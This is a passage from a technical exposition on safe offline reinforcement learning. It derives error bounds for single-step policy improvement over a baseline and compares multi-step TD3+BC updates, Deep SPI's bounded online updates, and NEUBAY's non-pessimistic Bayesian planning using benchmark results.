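Jiang and Xie list it as a special case of a more general lemma. In every state where the new policy keeps the baseline's action, the bracket is exactly zero, so errors there cancel completely. If the estimate of $Q_B(x,a)$ is off by at most $\eta(x,a)$, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most

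$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{x:\ \pi(x)\ne\pi_B(x)}u_\pi(x)\,\big[\eta(x,\pi(x))+\eta(x,\pi_B(x))\big].$$

ARBRM's shortfall bound also included errors in states where the new policy follows the baseline. Here those errors matter only if they affect the estimated value of the departure from the baseline that leads to those states, and the planner estimates that value as a single average.

A variation on the earlier examples shows the benefit of single-step improvement. In the first state, the baseline stops and earns 0.5. A move whose model is known exactly leads instead to one of 100 states, each with four records of the baseline's action. That action yields $+10$ with probability 0.4 and $-10$ otherwise, so its expected value is $-2$. Each of these states also has an exit worth exactly 0. ARBRM takes the better of the exit and the estimated value in each state. Because some states have good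 records by chance, the average of these maxima is about 1.0. ARBRM therefore makes the move in about 99% of datasets, and then earns about $-1.05$. Single-step improvement averages all 400 recorded outcomes, estimates the move's value at roughly $-2$, and therefore stops.

The method still chooses among noisy estimates. In the company's case, where actions don't affect later states, it is the same as nominal planning and makes the same mistakes. It would also repeat ARBRM's mistake with a single second state and four records. To be safe, the planner must switch from the baseline only if the alternative's estimate minus its error bound is above the baseline's estimate plus its error bound. Every bracket is then at least zero, and the new policy is safe whichever states it visits, as long as the error bounds hold.

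This test is easy to compute and accounts for all errors. With 10,000 visits to each of the company's states and 5% exploration, a standard bound on averages bounds the error at 0.15 for an alternative and 0.02 for the baseline's action, so an alternative passes if its estimated chance of a sale is at least 0.17 higher than that of the baseline's action. When later rewards matter, the errors grow with the range of the returns. At $\gamma=0.9$ that range is $20R_{\max}$, so 167 records leave an error of about $3R_{\max}$.

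At 5% exploration, about 40% of ten-step continuations contain another trial, so the averages describe the behaviour policy and only approximate the baseline. The method also fails to find improvements that need two changes. Suppose an alternative gives a reward of $-1$ now and leads to a state where a second alternative gives 10 but the baseline gives 0. The first alternative's value when followed by the baseline is $-1$, so the planner never takes it.

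### One step or several

Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, compared one large policy update with several small ones. They use "step" in a slightly different sense. They start from TD3+BC, a method that trains a policy to score well on a value estimate while staying close to the recorded actions. A parameter $T$ sets the weight of the value estimate relative to closeness. Their alternative divides $T$ among a chain of policies, each trained to stay close to the one before it.

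In theory, two steps can reach policies that no single step can. In one example, a single step of size $h$ from $(1,1)$ ends at $\big(\tfrac{1}{1+h},\tfrac{1}{1+2h}\big)$. Two steps of size 1 end at $(\tfrac14,\tfrac19)$, but a single step needs $h=3$ to reach a first coordinate of $\tfrac14$, and it then ends at $(\tfrac14,\tfrac17)$.

The table shows average scores over nine D4RL datasets, with four training runs per setting.

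| Strength of the update | One step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| $T$ above 1.5 and up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| $T$ above 10 and up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

Splitting the update makes little difference when $T$ is small but a large difference when $T$ is bigger. The reason is less clear. In these runs, the value estimate follows the first policy in the chain, which has a smaller share of $T$ and stays closer to the data. When Choi and colleagues tied the later policies to the first one instead of to their predecessors, the average barely changed, so tying each policy to its predecessor can't explain the gain.

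Further tests used a value estimate that doesn't depend on the policy being trained, which is closer to single-step improvement as described above. Extra steps helped on some datasets, but on two datasets of expert behaviour, longer chains of steps collapsed at a setting where one step still did well. The study found the best settings only by testing in the simulator, so it gives no rule for choosing the number of steps from the data alone.

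### Small steps with fresh data

A second improvement step is risky because the data were collected under the old policy. An online learner can collect new data after each update. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) studies this online setting. In one of its examples, the current policy almost never takes an action that leads to a harmful region. The learned model wrongly assigns a reward of 20 there, but its average error stays small because the region rarely appears in the data. Planning with the model then sends the agent into that region.

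Delgrange and colleagues limit how far the policy can move before new data arrive. Each update may multiply an action's probability by at most a constant between 1 and 2. If the constant is 1.5, an update also can't cut the probability by more than half. An action with a probability of 1% then needs at least ten updates to pass 50%, and each round adds data on its results. They prove that if the states and actions are finite and the values exact, these updates never make the policy worse and converge to the best one. They also give results for learned models with small prediction errors. On 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or exceeded PPO, a standard method that also limits policy changes.

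The first policy has to give every action a nonzero probability. This rule can't change a deterministic baseline, because multiplying a probability of zero by 1.5 still gives zero.

### Planning without pessimism

All these methods give up possible gains to avoid losses. Ni, Derman and colleagues argue in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2026, first released in December 2025) that this is often a bad trade-off. They maximise the average return over many plausible models, using a policy with memory that adapts to what has happened since deployment.

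The simplest example has two actions and 100 rounds. The records cover only the first action, which succeeds half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic planner takes the first action in every round. The adaptive policy tries the second action for a while and then settles on the better one. If the second action succeeds 20% of the time, ten trials of it reduce the expected total from 50 successes to 47. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the policy can gain about 40 successes. If every success rate is equally likely, knowing the second action's rate would add an average of 0.125 successes per round.

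The argument is strong when the baseline is poor and a few bad rounds do little harm. But under some plausible models the adaptive policy does worse than the baseline, so it is not safe in the sense used here.

For larger problems, NEUBAY trains 100 models, then trains the policy on simulated runs that each use one model and often last 64 to 512 steps. Shorter runs rely more on an estimate of the rewards that come after them, and without pessimism that estimate tends to be far too high. At $\gamma=0.99$, the estimate keeps 95% of its weight after five steps and 13% after 200. The usual concern about long runs is that errors accumulate. NEUBAY ends a run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. A stricter cut-off, which shortens the runs, lowered its average on the first benchmark in the table from 80.1 to 22.5.

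| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method that uses a model |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, D4RL (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking robots, narrower data (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Handling objects (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The right-hand column shows the score of the best of many rival methods on each benchmark. NEUBAY had the highest average score on seven of the 33 datasets. It was among the best methods on five of the 11 datasets from poor policies and five of the seven from middling policies with fairly varied data, but on only three of the 15 from middling policies with narrow data. A log from a deterministic baseline with rare trials is narrow in the same way.

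Adding a small penalty for uncertainty left NEUBAY's average score on the first benchmark almost unchanged, and a large one lowered it to 57.4. The effects on individual datasets were very different. On one, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106.

The scores are averages over training runs, which sometimes differed widely. On one dataset, the mean was 24.5 with a standard deviation of 28.5. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by testing the resulting policies in the true environment. This is common on these benchmarks, but an organisation that refuses to deploy an untested policy can't tune a method that way.
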